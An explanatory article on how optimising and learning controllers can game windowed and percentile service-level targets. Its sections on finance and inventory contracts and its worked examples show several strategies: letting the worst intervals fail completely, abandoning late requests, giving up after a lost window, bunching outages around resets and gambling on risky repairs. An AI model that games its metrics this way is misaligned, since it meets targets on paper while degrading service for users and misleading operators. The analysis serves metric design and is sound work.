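# How optimising controllers game windowed and percentile service-level metrics

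## What do windowed and percentile metrics count?

Operators of online services usually judge them by a few summary figures, such as the share of requests answered within 200 milliseconds or the share of the month during which customers could use the service. In many systems, the program that allocates servers and sets priorities works towards the same figures, and some of these programs learn how to reach them. Every such figure leaves out part of what happened, so a program that optimises it well may end up putting its failures in the part left out.

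A *service-level metric* is a number that summarises how well a service did, such as its latency (the time it takes to respond), error rate or availability. A *service-level objective* (SLO) is the target value for such a metric, and a *service-level agreement* (SLA) is a contract that attaches payments or penalties to that target. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, distinguishes the two by whether missing the target has an explicit consequence. If it has none, the target is an SLO.

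### From requests to a verdict

Suppose a service receives *N* requests during a *measurement window*, the period over which the operator computes the metric. The operator marks each request as good or as a *violation*, for instance if it failed or took longer than 200 ms. The operator then counts the violations, *B*, and computes the good share, *C* = 1 − *B*/*N*. The service meets its SLO if *C* ≥ *s*, where *s* is a target such as 0.99.

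The 99th percentile (p99) is the value that 99% of the measurements do not exceed, so "p99 of at most 200 ms" means the same as "at least 99% of requests within 200 ms".

The unit the operator marks can also be a stretch of time. Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring* gives the example of an SLO that requires 95th-percentile latency to stay below 100 ms in at least 99% of ten-minute windows. The operator goes through the three steps twice, once for the requests in each window and once for the windows in the month.

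### The arithmetic of allowances

Any target below 100% permits some violations. Engineers call this allowance an error budget. For a target *s* and *N* requests, it is (1 − *s*) × *N*. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes a service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests in four weeks. The service may fail 3,000 requests, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget. For time-based targets, *N* is the number of minutes in the window. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target permits 43.2 minutes of outage, as Google's *Availability Table* also shows.

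| Target | Permitted outage per day | per 30 days | per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 1.44 minutes | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 8.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 52.6 minutes |

The percentage alone therefore says little about the longest outage a customer may face. A service with a 99.9% target for each day can be down for a minute and a half at a stretch without missing it, while the same target over a year tolerates a whole lost working day. (Windows that restart the count at a fixed date have further effects of their own.)

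With a percentile metric, the allowance is a number of requests. Over 10,000 requests, p99 does not depend on how slow the slowest 100 are. If 9,900 requests take 50 ms and the other 100 take 201 ms, p99 is 50 ms and the mean is about 52 ms. If those 100 take a minute each, p99 is still 50 ms, but the mean rises to about 650 ms.

When an SLO allows some windows to fail and some requests in the remaining windows to be slow, the two allowances add up. In Google Cloud's ten-minute example, a 30-day month has 4,320 windows. Every request may be slow in 43 of them, and 5% of requests may be slow in each of the others. With even traffic, the service can meet its 99% SLO while nearly 6% of all requests miss the limit.

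Contracts for AI services have the same structure. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, the price list for a faster paid tier, promises 99.9% uptime for every model listed and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a speed of "99% > 80 tokens per second" (a token is a short piece of text). It lists no latency SLA for GPT-6 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise agreements may provide credits when the service misses a latency target. Microsoft's *Priority processing* sets similar targets for OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. According to a footnote, the company calculates them from the median request in each five minutes, so almost half the requests in that time could probably be slower than the stated speed, by any amount, without affecting the result.

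### What the figure discards

Marking each measurement as good or bad discards the size of a violation. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) discusses the SLA for G Suite, Google's office software, which defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%. Under that rule, an error rate of 5.1% counts the same as one of 99%. Payments can also ignore the size of a violation. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, the contract for rented virtual machines, sets a monthly uptime target of 99.9% for most single machines. If uptime is below that but at least 95%, the customer receives a credit of 10% of the bill. In a 30-day month, 44 minutes of outage therefore earns the same credit as 35 hours. Within that band the credit is a *step penalty*, one that stays the same however far the service exceeds the limit. The credit rises to 25% of the bill when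 uptime is below 95%, and to the whole bill when it is below 90%.

Aggregation then removes the timing. Hauer and colleagues compare a service that works badly for 10 seconds at the top of every hour with one that works badly for 6 hours at peak time once a quarter. Over 90 days, both add up to 21,600 seconds, but a retry normally succeeds in the first service, while users of the second lose most of a day's work. Mogul and Wilkes (2019) similarly argue in *Nines are Not Enough* that, for a shop, an outage on Black Friday is far worse than one of the same length on a quiet day in March. Counting requests instead of minutes helps by giving busy hours more weight, but it still does not distinguish one long failure from many scattered ones.

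The third loss is whatever never enters the sample. A server's log cannot contain requests that failed to reach the server. Users also change their behaviour during an outage, as Hauer and colleagues point out, and many stop trying. If a service is up for three hours with 1,000 requests an hour and then down for three hours with only 100 requests an hour, its success rate is 91%, although it was down half the time. Automatic retries can push the error the other way by inflating the count of failures. Eligibility rules can also exclude requests. If a latency metric covers only successful responses, it omits a request that hangs for a minute and then fails, even though Google Cloud describes slow errors as the outcome that users tolerate least.

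The best-known case of missing samples comes from performance testing. Tene (2013), in *Coordinated Omission*, examined a test of logging software in which each thread sent a message, waited for the call to return and sent the next about a millisecond later. Calls normally took a few microseconds, but ten took 536 ms. Each of those ten kept its thread from making about 535 further measurements that would also have been bad. Tene added the missing 5,350 values to the 5 million recorded ones and concluded that the 99.95th percentile was at least 268 ms. Brooker (2023) confirms that a test that waits for each answer can badly underestimate the tail, meaning the worst outcomes, of a service whose real clients do not wait for one another. Nobody in these cases was trying to make the figure look better.

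### Why operators use these figures all the same

Contracts partly explain what these metrics count. Mogul and Wilkes, who both worked at Google, observe that customers and product managers want simple agreements, lawyers tend to think in binary terms, and providers want to pay out only for rare and egregious failures. A threshold on one number suits all of them. A richer set of targets would describe customers' needs better, but Mogul and Wilkes cite earlier work suggesting that an unscrupulous provider could game it.

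An average can hide a group of slow requests that a high percentile would reveal. Google's handbook shows a service that answers a typical request in about 50 ms, while 5% of requests take twenty times as long. Over the day, the slow requests got markedly slower, but an alert based on average latency would have shown no change. Google also reports that people in user studies preferred a slightly slower system to one with very variable response times.

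Percentiles are also stable. If one request in 10,000 hangs for an hour and the rest take 50 ms, the mean jumps to 410 ms but p99 does not move, which is better for an engineer who wants to know whether the service as a whole has changed. The same insensitivity lets 100 requests take a minute each without affecting p99. Google's advice to set several thresholds, such as 90% of requests within 100 ms and 99% within 400 ms, constrains more of the distribution but still sets no limit on the slowest 1%.

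### From target to reward

A *controller* is a program that repeatedly sets resources, priorities or outputs in response to the state of a system. Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software on clusters of machines, includes a simple one that adds copies of a program when processor use passes a threshold. According to *SLO-Scaler* (2026), the weakness of this controller is that processor use does not capture latency, whereas operators typically set their targets on the 95th or 99th percentile of response time. Researchers have therefore built controllers that learn from the target itself. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. A difference between two outcomes affects what the program learns only if it changes the reward.

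Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autothrottle*, describe a controller of this kind for applications made up of many small services. Local programs adjust each service's processor quota so that it runs out of quota in a set fraction of short time slices. Once a minute a central learner chooses that fraction for two groups of services, with nine options for each and so 81 possible actions. The learner is a contextual bandit, a light form of RL that considers only the immediate result of an action. It observes the current request rate and learns to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

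- If the service met the SLO, the cost is the processor allocation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- If the service missed the SLO, the cost is the tail latency, scaled to lie between 2 and 3.

Even the smallest violation therefore has a higher cost than meeting the limit with the most wasteful allocation. The cost rises with tail latency above the limit but doesn't depend on latency below it, so the lowest-cost behaviour is to run close to the limit. Wang and colleagues replayed 21 days of traffic from a cloud provider, using the first day for training and tuning, with a limit of 200 ms on each hour's p99. As expected, Autothrottle kept p99 closer to 200 ms than a hand-tuned Kubernetes controller did. It also used 12.1 fewer processor cores on average and missed the hourly target 5 times, compared with 71 for the Kubernetes controller.

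The experimenters report no gaming, and the design rules out some kinds. The learner does not observe how much of the hour's allowance is left and does not plan beyond the next minute, so it cannot learn to save its violations for an hour that has already exceeded its allowance. It could still make the slowest 1% of requests worse, because the cost includes nothing about them beyond p99. The experimenters could not have told whether this happened, since they recorded only processor use and p99 for each hour. To reduce noise, the learner also trains on the median cost of similar past minutes, which hides an action's occasional very bad results.

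Rewards built on SLOs remain common. *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives its controller full reward for latencies up to 20 ms, a linearly falling reward from 20 to 50 ms and a sharp penalty above 50 ms. *SAIR* (2026) measures the severity of a violation by how far p99 exceeds its limit, which again ignores anything slower than p99.

### Using an allowance and defeating its purpose

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The corresponding term in machine learning is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Both can happen without any intention to deceive.

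Using up an allowance is not reward hacking in itself. Google wants its teams to use theirs for releasing new software, which sometimes breaks things, and to stop releasing when the allowance runs out. It has also taken Chubby, an internal service that many others depend on, offline on purpose, because Chubby was so reliable that other teams had started to assume it would never fail. Those outages count as violations, though their purpose is to help the system as a whole.

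If a controller has a limit of 200 ms and a request has already waited 201 ms, finishing that request can't improve the metric, while a new request can still count as good. A controller that always serves new requests first may leave the late one waiting indefinitely, and in some models this is provably optimal. The metric counts one bad request whether it finishes slightly late or never finishes, but an operator who accepted 1% of violations probably had only slightly late requests in mind.

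## Why can a percentile limit make the worst cases worse?

A controller can abandon whole intervals for the same reason it abandons a late request. If it may miss its limit in a set share of intervals, its best plan is to miss the limit in the intervals where meeting it would take the most resources, and extra delay in those intervals brings no further penalty. A short calculation shows this. Two economists worked out a fuller version for investors in 2001, and later work shows when the result holds.

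### The cheapest policy under a percentile limit

Suppose each interval has a state *s*, such as a level of load, which occurs with probability *p*(*s*). The controller observes the state and chooses a capacity *a*(*s*), which costs one per unit. More capacity means lower latency. The controller's task is to minimise average capacity subject to a *chance constraint*, a rule that the probability of a violation must not exceed a set level α:

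minimise Σ *p*(*s*) *a*(*s*) subject to P(latency > limit) ≤ α

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the constraint with a price. Let the controller pay λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for every interval in violation. It then minimises

Σ *p*(*s*) [*a*(*s*) + λ*v*(*s*)],

where *v*(*s*) is 1 if the interval is a violation and 0 if not. Each term involves only one state, so the controller can solve each state separately, and in each state only two capacities are worth considering. One is the least capacity that meets the limit. The other is the smallest capacity the system allows, because a violation costs λ however slow the service is. The difference between the two is what the controller saves by failing. It fails if that saving is greater than λ.

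Raising λ makes violations rarer, and the right value makes their probability equal α. The controller therefore violates the limit first in the state where compliance would worsen its objective most, then in the next such state, and so on until the total probability of violation reaches α.

No other policy that respects the constraint is cheaper. For this λ, the policy has the lowest possible total of capacity cost and violation payments, and its violation payments average exactly λα. A rival that respects the constraint pays at most λα for violations, so if it also used less capacity, its total would be lower, which is impossible. (If a state is more frequent than the remaining allowance, the controller fails in only some of the intervals with that state.)

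### Ten load levels

In a simple example, a service has ten equally frequent load levels, *s* = 1 to 10, and its latency with *a* units of capacity is 200*s*/*a* ms. Capacity can be fractional but must be at least 1 unit. Latency may exceed 200 ms in up to 10% of intervals. Staying within 200 ms at level *s* takes *s* units, so exceeding it there saves up to *s* − 1 units. The largest saving is 9 units at level 10, which accounts for exactly 10% of intervals. Capacity use is therefore lowest with *a* = *s* up to level 9 and *a* = 1 at level 10.

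| Policy | Average capacity | Worst latency | Intervals over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit at every level | 5.5 | 200 ms | 0% |
| Miss it narrowly at level 10 (*a* = 9.9) | 5.49 | 202 ms | 10% |
| Miss it at level 2 (*a* = 1) | 5.4 | 400 ms | 10% |
| Miss it at level 10 with minimum capacity | 4.6 | 2,000 ms | 10% |

All four policies meet the objective. The last uses 16% less capacity than full compliance, while mean latency rises from 200 to 380 ms.

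If the load level is also the number of requests, level 10 carries 10 of every 55 requests, so 18% of requests are slow although only 10% of intervals are. Applying the limit to requests instead of intervals would not remove the incentive, because the saving per slow request, (*s* − 1)/*s*, is still highest at level 10. The controller would run out of allowance sooner, after failing in 55% of the level-10 intervals.

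A controller can choose the last policy in the table without ever being given the percentile target. It does so if it incurs a step penalty of between 8 and 9 units for each interval in violation. With a penalty above 9 it never fails, and with a penalty of 5.5 it fails at levels 7 to 10. In each case, how slow the failures are doesn't affect its choice. It would if the penalty grew with latency or if the limit applied to the average of the worst 10% of intervals.

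So far the percentile limit has not made the peak worse than having no limit. A controller that minimises only capacity would, without a limit, use one unit at every level, so latency at level 10 would be 2,000 ms anyway. The limit makes the peak worse when meeting it requires moving capacity that the controller would otherwise use at the peak. Suppose the budget is an average of 4.6 units and the controller minimises mean latency. Without a limit, it sets capacity in proportion to the square root of *s*, and latency at level 10 is 309 ms. Six of the ten levels exceed 200 ms, so the service misses its objective. The only way to meet the objective on the same budget is the last policy in the table, which raises peak latency from 309 to 2,000 ms and mean latency from 219 to 380 ms.

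### An investor with a value-at-risk limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) analyses an investor who also has a fixed budget. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that an investor exceeds only with a set probability α, so it is a percentile of losses. Banks use it to limit how much risk their traders take.

The investor starts with wealth *W*(0), trades a bond and several stocks, and wants to maximise the expected utility of final wealth *W*. Utility *u* rises with wealth but ever more slowly. The market is complete, which means that the investor can arrange any pattern of final wealth across states by paying for it. The price of one unit of wealth in a state, divided by the probability of that state, is ξ. It is high in states where the economy has done badly. The investor's problem is to

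maximise E[*u*(*W*)] subject to E[ξ*W*] ≤ ξ(0)*W*(0) and P(*W* ≥ *F*) ≥ 1 − α.

The investor faces a budget constraint and a VaR limit, which allows wealth to fall below a floor *F* with probability at most α. Setting α to 1 removes the limit, and setting it to 0 requires the investor to keep wealth at or above *F* in every state.

Proposition 1 of the paper divides the states into three regions:

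- **Good states** (ξ below a threshold ξ₁): the investor holds *I*(*y*ξ), where *I* is the inverse of marginal utility and *y* is the multiplier on the budget. An investor without a limit follows the same formula with a lower *y*.
- **Intermediate states** (ξ from ξ₁ to ξ₂): the investor holds exactly *F*.
- **Bad states** (ξ above ξ₂): the investor goes back to *I*(*y*ξ), which is now well below *F*.

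The lower threshold is the point at which *I*(*y*ξ) falls to the floor. The upper threshold is the value that ξ exceeds with probability exactly α, so it doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or tastes.

The proof works state by state, like the derivation for the controller. Basak and Shapiro add a fixed bonus to the investor's objective in every state where wealth reaches *F*, which plays the part of λ. In each state the investor then compares two options, *F* and *I*(*y*ξ). As ξ rises, the net gain from giving up the floor grows at the rate *y*(*F* − *I*(*y*ξ)), which is positive wherever *I*(*y*ξ) is below *F*. There is thus a single point beyond which giving up is better. The limit counts only the probability of a state, so abandoning an expensive state frees more money than abandoning an equally likely cheap one. The investor also uses the whole allowance, since holding any of it back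 would mean paying for insurance that the limit does not require. (Basak and Shapiro prove that a plan of this form is optimal but give no general conditions under which one exists.)

Large losses grow because insuring the intermediate states costs money. With a fixed budget, the investor has to accept less wealth in all other states, including the bad ones. In one of the paper's numerical cases, the investor has logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon, starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9 and α = 1%, and the thresholds for ξ are 0.99 and 2.23. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) gives *y* = 1.12 for the same case, compared with 1 for an investor without a limit. With logarithmic utility, *I*(*y*ξ) is 1/(*y*ξ), so wealth drops from 0.90 to 0.40 at the upper threshold, where an investor without a limit would have 0.45. Throughout the worst 1% of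 states, the investor with the limit is 11% poorer than the one without.

Proposition 2 proves that expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it, for a standard family of utility functions and when the interest rate and the reward for risk are constant. The increase is modest in the cases Basak and Shapiro computed, at 1% to 10% of the loss in the bad states. It is much smaller than in the ten-level example because the investor's utility function still discourages very low wealth, whereas nothing similar restrains the controller.

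The limit also changes behaviour before the final date. When the state is close to the upper threshold, the investor holds more stocks than an investor without a limit would, because a lucky run could still lift wealth to the floor and the limit does not count how far wealth falls if the bet fails. (Under a limit on the average of the worst outcomes, by contrast, *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) finds that the best policy is to take less risk after losses.)

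Basak and Shapiro suggest that such bets could help to explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they did not test this on trading data. In their model of a whole market with VaR investors, volatility is higher when prices are falling. In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002) changed the time horizon of that model and found that VaR limits usually made the market calmer and severe losses rarer. But in some cases the limits made extreme losses more likely, typically when α was high or investors consumed a large share of their wealth.

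### Limiting the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro's own remedy is to limit the present value of the shortfall below the floor:

E[ξ(*F* − *W*) · 1(*W* ≤ *F*)] ≤ ε,

where 1(*W* ≤ *F*) equals 1 when wealth is at or below the floor and 0 otherwise. The solution again has three regions, and the investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in the worst states, where insurance is dearest. But every further unit of loss now uses up some of ε, so it pays to keep partial insurance. Wealth in the bad states is at least as high as it would be without a limit, and the investor never holds a larger share of stocks than an investor without one.

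With logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and α = 1%, the VaR investor's shortfall has a present value of about 0.5% of starting wealth. If ε is also 0.5%, the two investors have about the same shortfall overall. But the VaR investor's shortfall occurs entirely in the worst 1% of states, where it is almost twice the other investor's. Across all the cases in the paper, this ratio ranges from 1.01 to 16. It is highest for investors with low risk aversion, long horizons and a tight ε. For cautious investors with a three-month horizon, the two limits lead to nearly the same losses in the worst states.

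### What changes when the limit applies continuously?

The VaR limit above applies to wealth on a single date, while banks usually check their traders' positions at least daily. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, instead applied the limit at every moment. They found that an investor with a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without, and that extreme losses become less likely. A limit on the average of the worst outcomes, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is then equivalent to some VaR limit.

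The explanation lies in how the model measures risk. According to *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints* (Pirvu and Žitković, 2007), the risk manager takes the current portfolio at each moment, assumes that its proportions will stay fixed over a short horizon and calculates the resulting VaR. Prices follow the Black–Scholes model, with no jumps and constant volatility. Under these assumptions, the investor can make the distribution of losses wider or narrower but cannot give it an unusual tail, so capping one percentile also limits the larger losses beyond it. Pirvu and Žitković reach a similar result in a more general market, where an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth responds best to such a limit by scaling down the whole portfolio.

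*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a trader who shares in gains but is almost indifferent to how large an extreme loss is. A VaR or expected shortfall limit that applies only to final wealth does not reduce the utility this trader can achieve, because the trader can build a payoff that nearly always yields a small gain and very rarely produces an enormous loss. A limit that applies at every moment can work if the trader can buy only the asset itself, and an effective limit is then mathematically the same as a cap on position size. Once the trader can buy options, even a continuous limit on expected shortfall fails, because the trader can buy a contract that satisfies the limit today and swap it for another whenever it nears the limit.

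A service is usually checked repeatedly, and its controller can act between checks. This is closer to the model in Shi and Werker's *Economic Costs and Benefits of Imposing Short-Horizon Value-at-Risk Type Regulation* (2011), which divides the investment period into equal parts with a VaR limit at the end of each. Basak and Shapiro state, without publishing the details, that repeated limits leave their three regions in place. Shi and Werker find that losses in bad states nevertheless shrink, because the investor needs enough wealth after one check to pass the next. But in the published version, *Short-horizon regulation for long-term investors* (2012), annual limits cost a pension plan that is 96% funded about 2.5–3.8% of its initial wealth over 15 years.

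This protection works because wealth lost in one period is missing in the next. In the ten-level example, nothing carries over, so the controller can fail completely at level 10 and still start the next interval with full capacity. A backlog would link the intervals, because unanswered requests add to the next interval's load and could cause further violations. But the controller can remove this link if it can drop old requests or always serve new ones first.

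### Sudden jumps

Zhang and colleagues added sudden price jumps to Basak and Shapiro's model and let the investor trade options. The three regions remain, but the upper threshold moves. If the investor ignores jumps when calculating it, wealth falls below the floor more often than α permits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why many institutions broke their VaR limits in the financial crisis. A controller that learned its load pattern in quiet months could make the same mistake by ignoring sudden system failures, though the operator would at least see from the metric that the limit was being broken too often.

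Their other conclusion, that jumps ease the problem, is more doubtful. They argue that investors who demand a higher reward for bearing jump risk insure a wider range of states. But the uninsured states still have a total probability of exactly α, and judging by the figures in their table, the investor does worse in those states. When the reward for jump risk is high enough to double the jump rate implied by market prices, *y* rises from 1.12 to 1.34. In the worst 1% of states, the investor is then about 25% poorer than one without a limit, compared with 11% when there is no such reward.

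### From portfolios to services

Some of the assumptions carry over easily to services. Compliance usually costs the most during peaks in load, as it does for the investor in bad states, and these peaks also affect the most users.

Only some controllers have a fixed budget. A cloud customer with a fixed monthly bill, or a group of services that share a cluster, has to take capacity from one place to use it in another. A controller that can rent unlimited servers does not, so the percentile limit doesn't protect the peak, but doesn't make it worse either. Whether the limit makes the worst cases worse also depends on what would have happened without it. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) studies a financial company that cares only about its surplus, and finds that a VaR limit keeps risk far below the unconstrained level in most states.

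The investor can choose any outcome in any state, but a controller often cannot. If the smallest possible capacity in the example were 5 units instead of 1, latency at level 10 could not exceed 400 ms. Slow scaling also restricts the controller when a peak is short, because servers cannot be removed in time. Priorities between requests can be changed more quickly than the number of servers, so they give the controller more freedom to choose where to fail.

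The controller must also recognise the hard states in time. Daily and weekly cycles make many peaks predictable, and controllers such as Autothrottle also observe the current load. Without information about load, the controller in the example would have to choose one capacity for all ten levels. The smallest capacity that meets the objective is 9 units, which gives a latency of 222 ms at level 10. With load information, the controller can reduce average capacity to 4.6 units, but the worst latency is nine times higher.

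The derivation describes the best policy, but a controller that learns by trial and error may not find it. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 8.5 units and the controller starts with 10 units of capacity at level 10. If it tries 9.9 units, the total of capacity and penalty jumps from 10 to 18.4. Violating the limit gives a lower total than complying only when capacity is below 1.5 units. A learner that changes capacity in small steps could stay at full compliance indefinitely, while one that tries the whole range of capacities will find the policy with the lower total.

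## What changes when the count restarts with each window?

The ten-level example gave every violation the same penalty, λ, which is correct when the limit applies to the long-run share of violations. If the operator instead counts violations over a fixed window and then resets the count, the penalty depends on the remaining allowance and time. A controller that tracks both can meet its target more cheaply than one that treats every interval alike, and users may get worse service as a result.

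### The price of a violation within a window

Suppose that *n* intervals of the window remain, including the current one, and that the metric still permits *b* violations. Let *V*(*n*, *b*) be the lowest expected total of capacity and penalty from now until the reset. In the ten-level example, meeting the limit at load level *s* takes *s* units of capacity and violating it takes 1. The controller therefore compares

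*s* + *V*(*n* − 1, *b*) with 1 + *V*(*n* − 1, *b* − 1)

and violates the limit if the saving, *s* − 1, is greater than

λ(*n*, *b*) = *V*(*n* − 1, *b* − 1) − *V*(*n* − 1, *b*).

When the window ends, *V* is 0 if the service met its target and equals the penalty *L* if it did not. Dynamic programming computes all other values by working backwards from there.

Take a window of ten intervals with one permitted violation and a penalty of 100 units, which is more than the controller could save by failing in all ten. As long as the violation is unused, its price develops as follows:

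| Intervals left | Price λ | Load levels at which the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.98 | 9 and 10 |
| 5 | 6.92 | 8 to 10 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 7 to 10 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 to 10 |

Early in the window, the controller saves its one allowed violation for a heavy load. In the last interval, it uses the violation at any load above the lowest, because an unused allowance expires at the reset. If broken hardware causes a second violation, the penalty is due whatever happens next. Further violations then add no penalty, so the controller runs on minimum capacity until the window ends.

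The price can be close to zero long before the outcome is certain. If the controller's later behaviour is fixed, one more violation matters only if the rest of the window would otherwise use up exactly what is left:

λ = *L* × P(later violations = *b*).

Suppose a service with a p99 target is halfway through a window of 10,000 requests, and 0.8% of its requests are slow. It can expect 40 more slow requests before the window ends. If it has 40 of its 100 permitted slow requests left, an extra slow request has a 6% chance of deciding whether it meets the target. That chance is below 0.1% with 60 left and about 0.02% with 20 left. In both of those cases, the controller has almost no reason to avoid a slow request unless it can sharply reduce the rate at which they occur.

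### Four ways to exploit a step penalty

The falling values in the table lead the controller to use its remaining downtime allowance at the end of the window. With 30-day months, a 99.9% monthly target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime per month. A service with no outages so far can go down 43.2 minutes before the month ends and stay down for the first 43.2 minutes of the next. Customers experience one 86.4-minute outage, but both months can still meet the target.

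Once a window has missed its target, the controller can stop prioritising the remaining requests in that window. In a p99 window of 10,000 requests, the 101st slow request triggers the whole penalty. If the first 101 requests are all slow, the other 9,899 can be slow too with no further penalty. Contracts whose penalties rise in several steps limit this, but in Google Cloud's contract for virtual machines the second step applies only after 36 hours of outage in a month.

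A controller can also gain by moving violations from other windows into a lost one. Suppose a system needs 60 minutes of maintenance in each of three months. If the work is done monthly, every month exceeds its allowance of 43.2 minutes. If the operator's scheduling program puts all 180 minutes in one month, only that month misses its target, and the service incurs one penalty instead of three.

A gamble can be attractive to a controller that is behind on its target. Suppose a service has 10 minutes of allowance left and needs a repair. The standard repair causes exactly 15 minutes of outage, so the service would miss its target. A riskier repair takes 5 minutes with probability 0.4 and 120 minutes with probability 0.6. Under a step penalty, the controller chooses the riskier repair because it offers a 40% chance of avoiding the penalty, even though it raises the expected outage from 15 to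 74 minutes. Basak and Shapiro's investor takes more risk near the upper threshold for the same reason. If the penalty were one unit for each minute beyond the allowance, the expected penalty would be 5 units for the standard repair and 66 for the riskier one.

### Evidence from inventory contracts

Suppliers of goods face a similar problem when a buyer reviews their service at regular intervals. Liang and Atkins (2013), in *Designing service level agreements for inventory management*, recommend a penalty proportional to the shortfall instead of a lump sum, which largely prevents gaming in their model. They find that buyers with high percentage targets normally do better with penalties than with bonuses. When penalties are proportional, they advise buyers to tolerate only small deviations from the target, even though some shortfalls are due to chance.

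*Service-Level Agreement with Dynamic Inventory Policy*, by Hosseinifard, Shao and Talluri, simulates how much a supplier can gain by tracking its own record. The supplier chooses its stock afresh in each period and discards what it doesn't sell. Demand averages 5 units. The metric is the share of periods in which the supplier met demand in full. At the end of each window, the supplier pays a lump-sum penalty if this share is below 80% and receives a lump-sum bonus if it is at least 90%.

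The best policy depends only on the number of periods left and the number of successes so far. In the last period, the best stock is zero if the supplier has already earned the bonus or can no longer avoid the penalty. With windows of ten periods and the lowest of the four storage costs, the simulation gave these results:

| Supplier's policy | Average share of periods with demand met | Windows that earn the bonus | Windows that incur the penalty |
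|---|---|---|---|
| Same stock in every period | 93.2% | 85.2% | 2.7% |
| Stock adjusted to the record | 89.6% | 96.1% | 0.1% |

The buyer pays the bonus more often and gets worse average service. Every window in which the adjusting supplier earned the bonus had exactly nine successes out of ten. Across the contracts in the study, adjusting stock within the window reduced the supplier's costs by 36–78% under lump sums.

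Under linear incentives the saving ranged from 0 to 53%, but Hosseinifard and colleagues note that the two schemes cannot be made equal in size, so the comparison is rough. Their linear scheme also has no penalty for a shortfall until service drops below 80%. With windows of 60 periods and a storage cost of 1 per unit, the adjusting supplier averages 79.8% service, compared with 86.7% for one that keeps its stock constant. This fits Liang and Atkins's advice to keep the tolerated deviation small.

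These calculations are for an ideal supplier. Katok, Thomas and Davis (2008), in *Inventory Service-Level Agreements as Coordination Mechanisms*, tested how people respond in an experiment with 76 students and 8 supply-chain managers. Demand in each period was a random number from 1 to 100. Participants earned a lump-sum bonus if they filled at least 95% of demand over a window of two or eight periods. A comparison group had no bonus.

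A profit-maximising participant would either make a serious effort to earn the bonus or make none. With eight periods and a bonus of 5 per period, the best stock is 51 units, barely more than the 50 that would be best without a bonus, and the chance of earning it is under 2%. With a bonus of 25, the best stock rises to 86 and the chance to 93%. People responded more gradually, and many kept trying when giving up would have earned them more. They stocked 63 units on average for the small bonus and 79 for the larger one, and met the target in 25% and 70% of windows respectively.

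With the highest bonus, students also stocked less for two-period windows (82 units) than for eight-period ones (86), although the best stock is higher for the shorter window (92 versus 88). Katok and colleagues attribute this to noisy feedback. In short windows, a stock that was too low still often filled every order, so participants had little reason to raise it. The difference disappears when only the first 12 decisions are compared, and the managers showed no clear difference. Participants had to fix one stock level for the whole window, so the experiment could not show whether people change their effort as the reset approaches.

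### Why linear pay removes the reward for timing

The classic argument for proportional incentives comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), which models an agent who sees results accumulate over a period and can adjust effort along the way. The best contract in this model is a linear function of running totals, so the order in which good and bad results arrive does not affect pay.

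If pay is *w* = *a* + *kX*, where *X* is the total result, one more unit of result adds *k* to pay regardless of the date or the agent's record. With a threshold bonus, the same unit can be worth the whole bonus if the agent is close to the target and nothing if the target is far off. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the linear result partly to the many strategies the agent could use to exploit a more complicated contract.

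Their proof needs strong assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, list four:

- The agent has exponential utility, so past earnings do not change the agent's attitude to risk.
- Effort has a cost in money.
- Random noise follows a normal distribution.
- Time is continuous.

In the continuous-time version, the agent can also change only the average rate of results, not their variability, which rules out the gamble on the repair. *Managerial Incentives* (Diamond, 1995) covers such gambles. If the agent can take any fair bet or buy any fair insurance, proportional pay costs the employer no more than any other contract that induces the same effort.

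Few services meet all these assumptions, since failures tend to come in bursts and load follows daily cycles. The assumptions are needed to show that linear pay is the best contract overall, but the narrower point about timing holds more widely. If a controller pays *p* for every violation, starting with the first, and one interval does not affect the next, then λ always equals *p* and the controller's record so far does not matter. The controller still fails in the hardest states, but it has no reason to rush before a reset or give up after a bad start.

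If the charge applies only to violations beyond the allowance, one more violation adds an expected charge of *p* × P(later violations ≥ *b*). In the p99 example, this is close to zero with 60 slow requests left in the allowance and close to *p* with 20 left. The controller no longer gives up when it is behind, but it still uses up any leftover allowance.

### Calendar and rolling windows

A calendar window restarts on a fixed date, while a rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 30 days. With a rolling window, the outage around midnight breaks a 99.9% target after 43.2 minutes, because the minutes before and after midnight fall within the same 30 days. A rolling window also has no date on which unused allowance expires.

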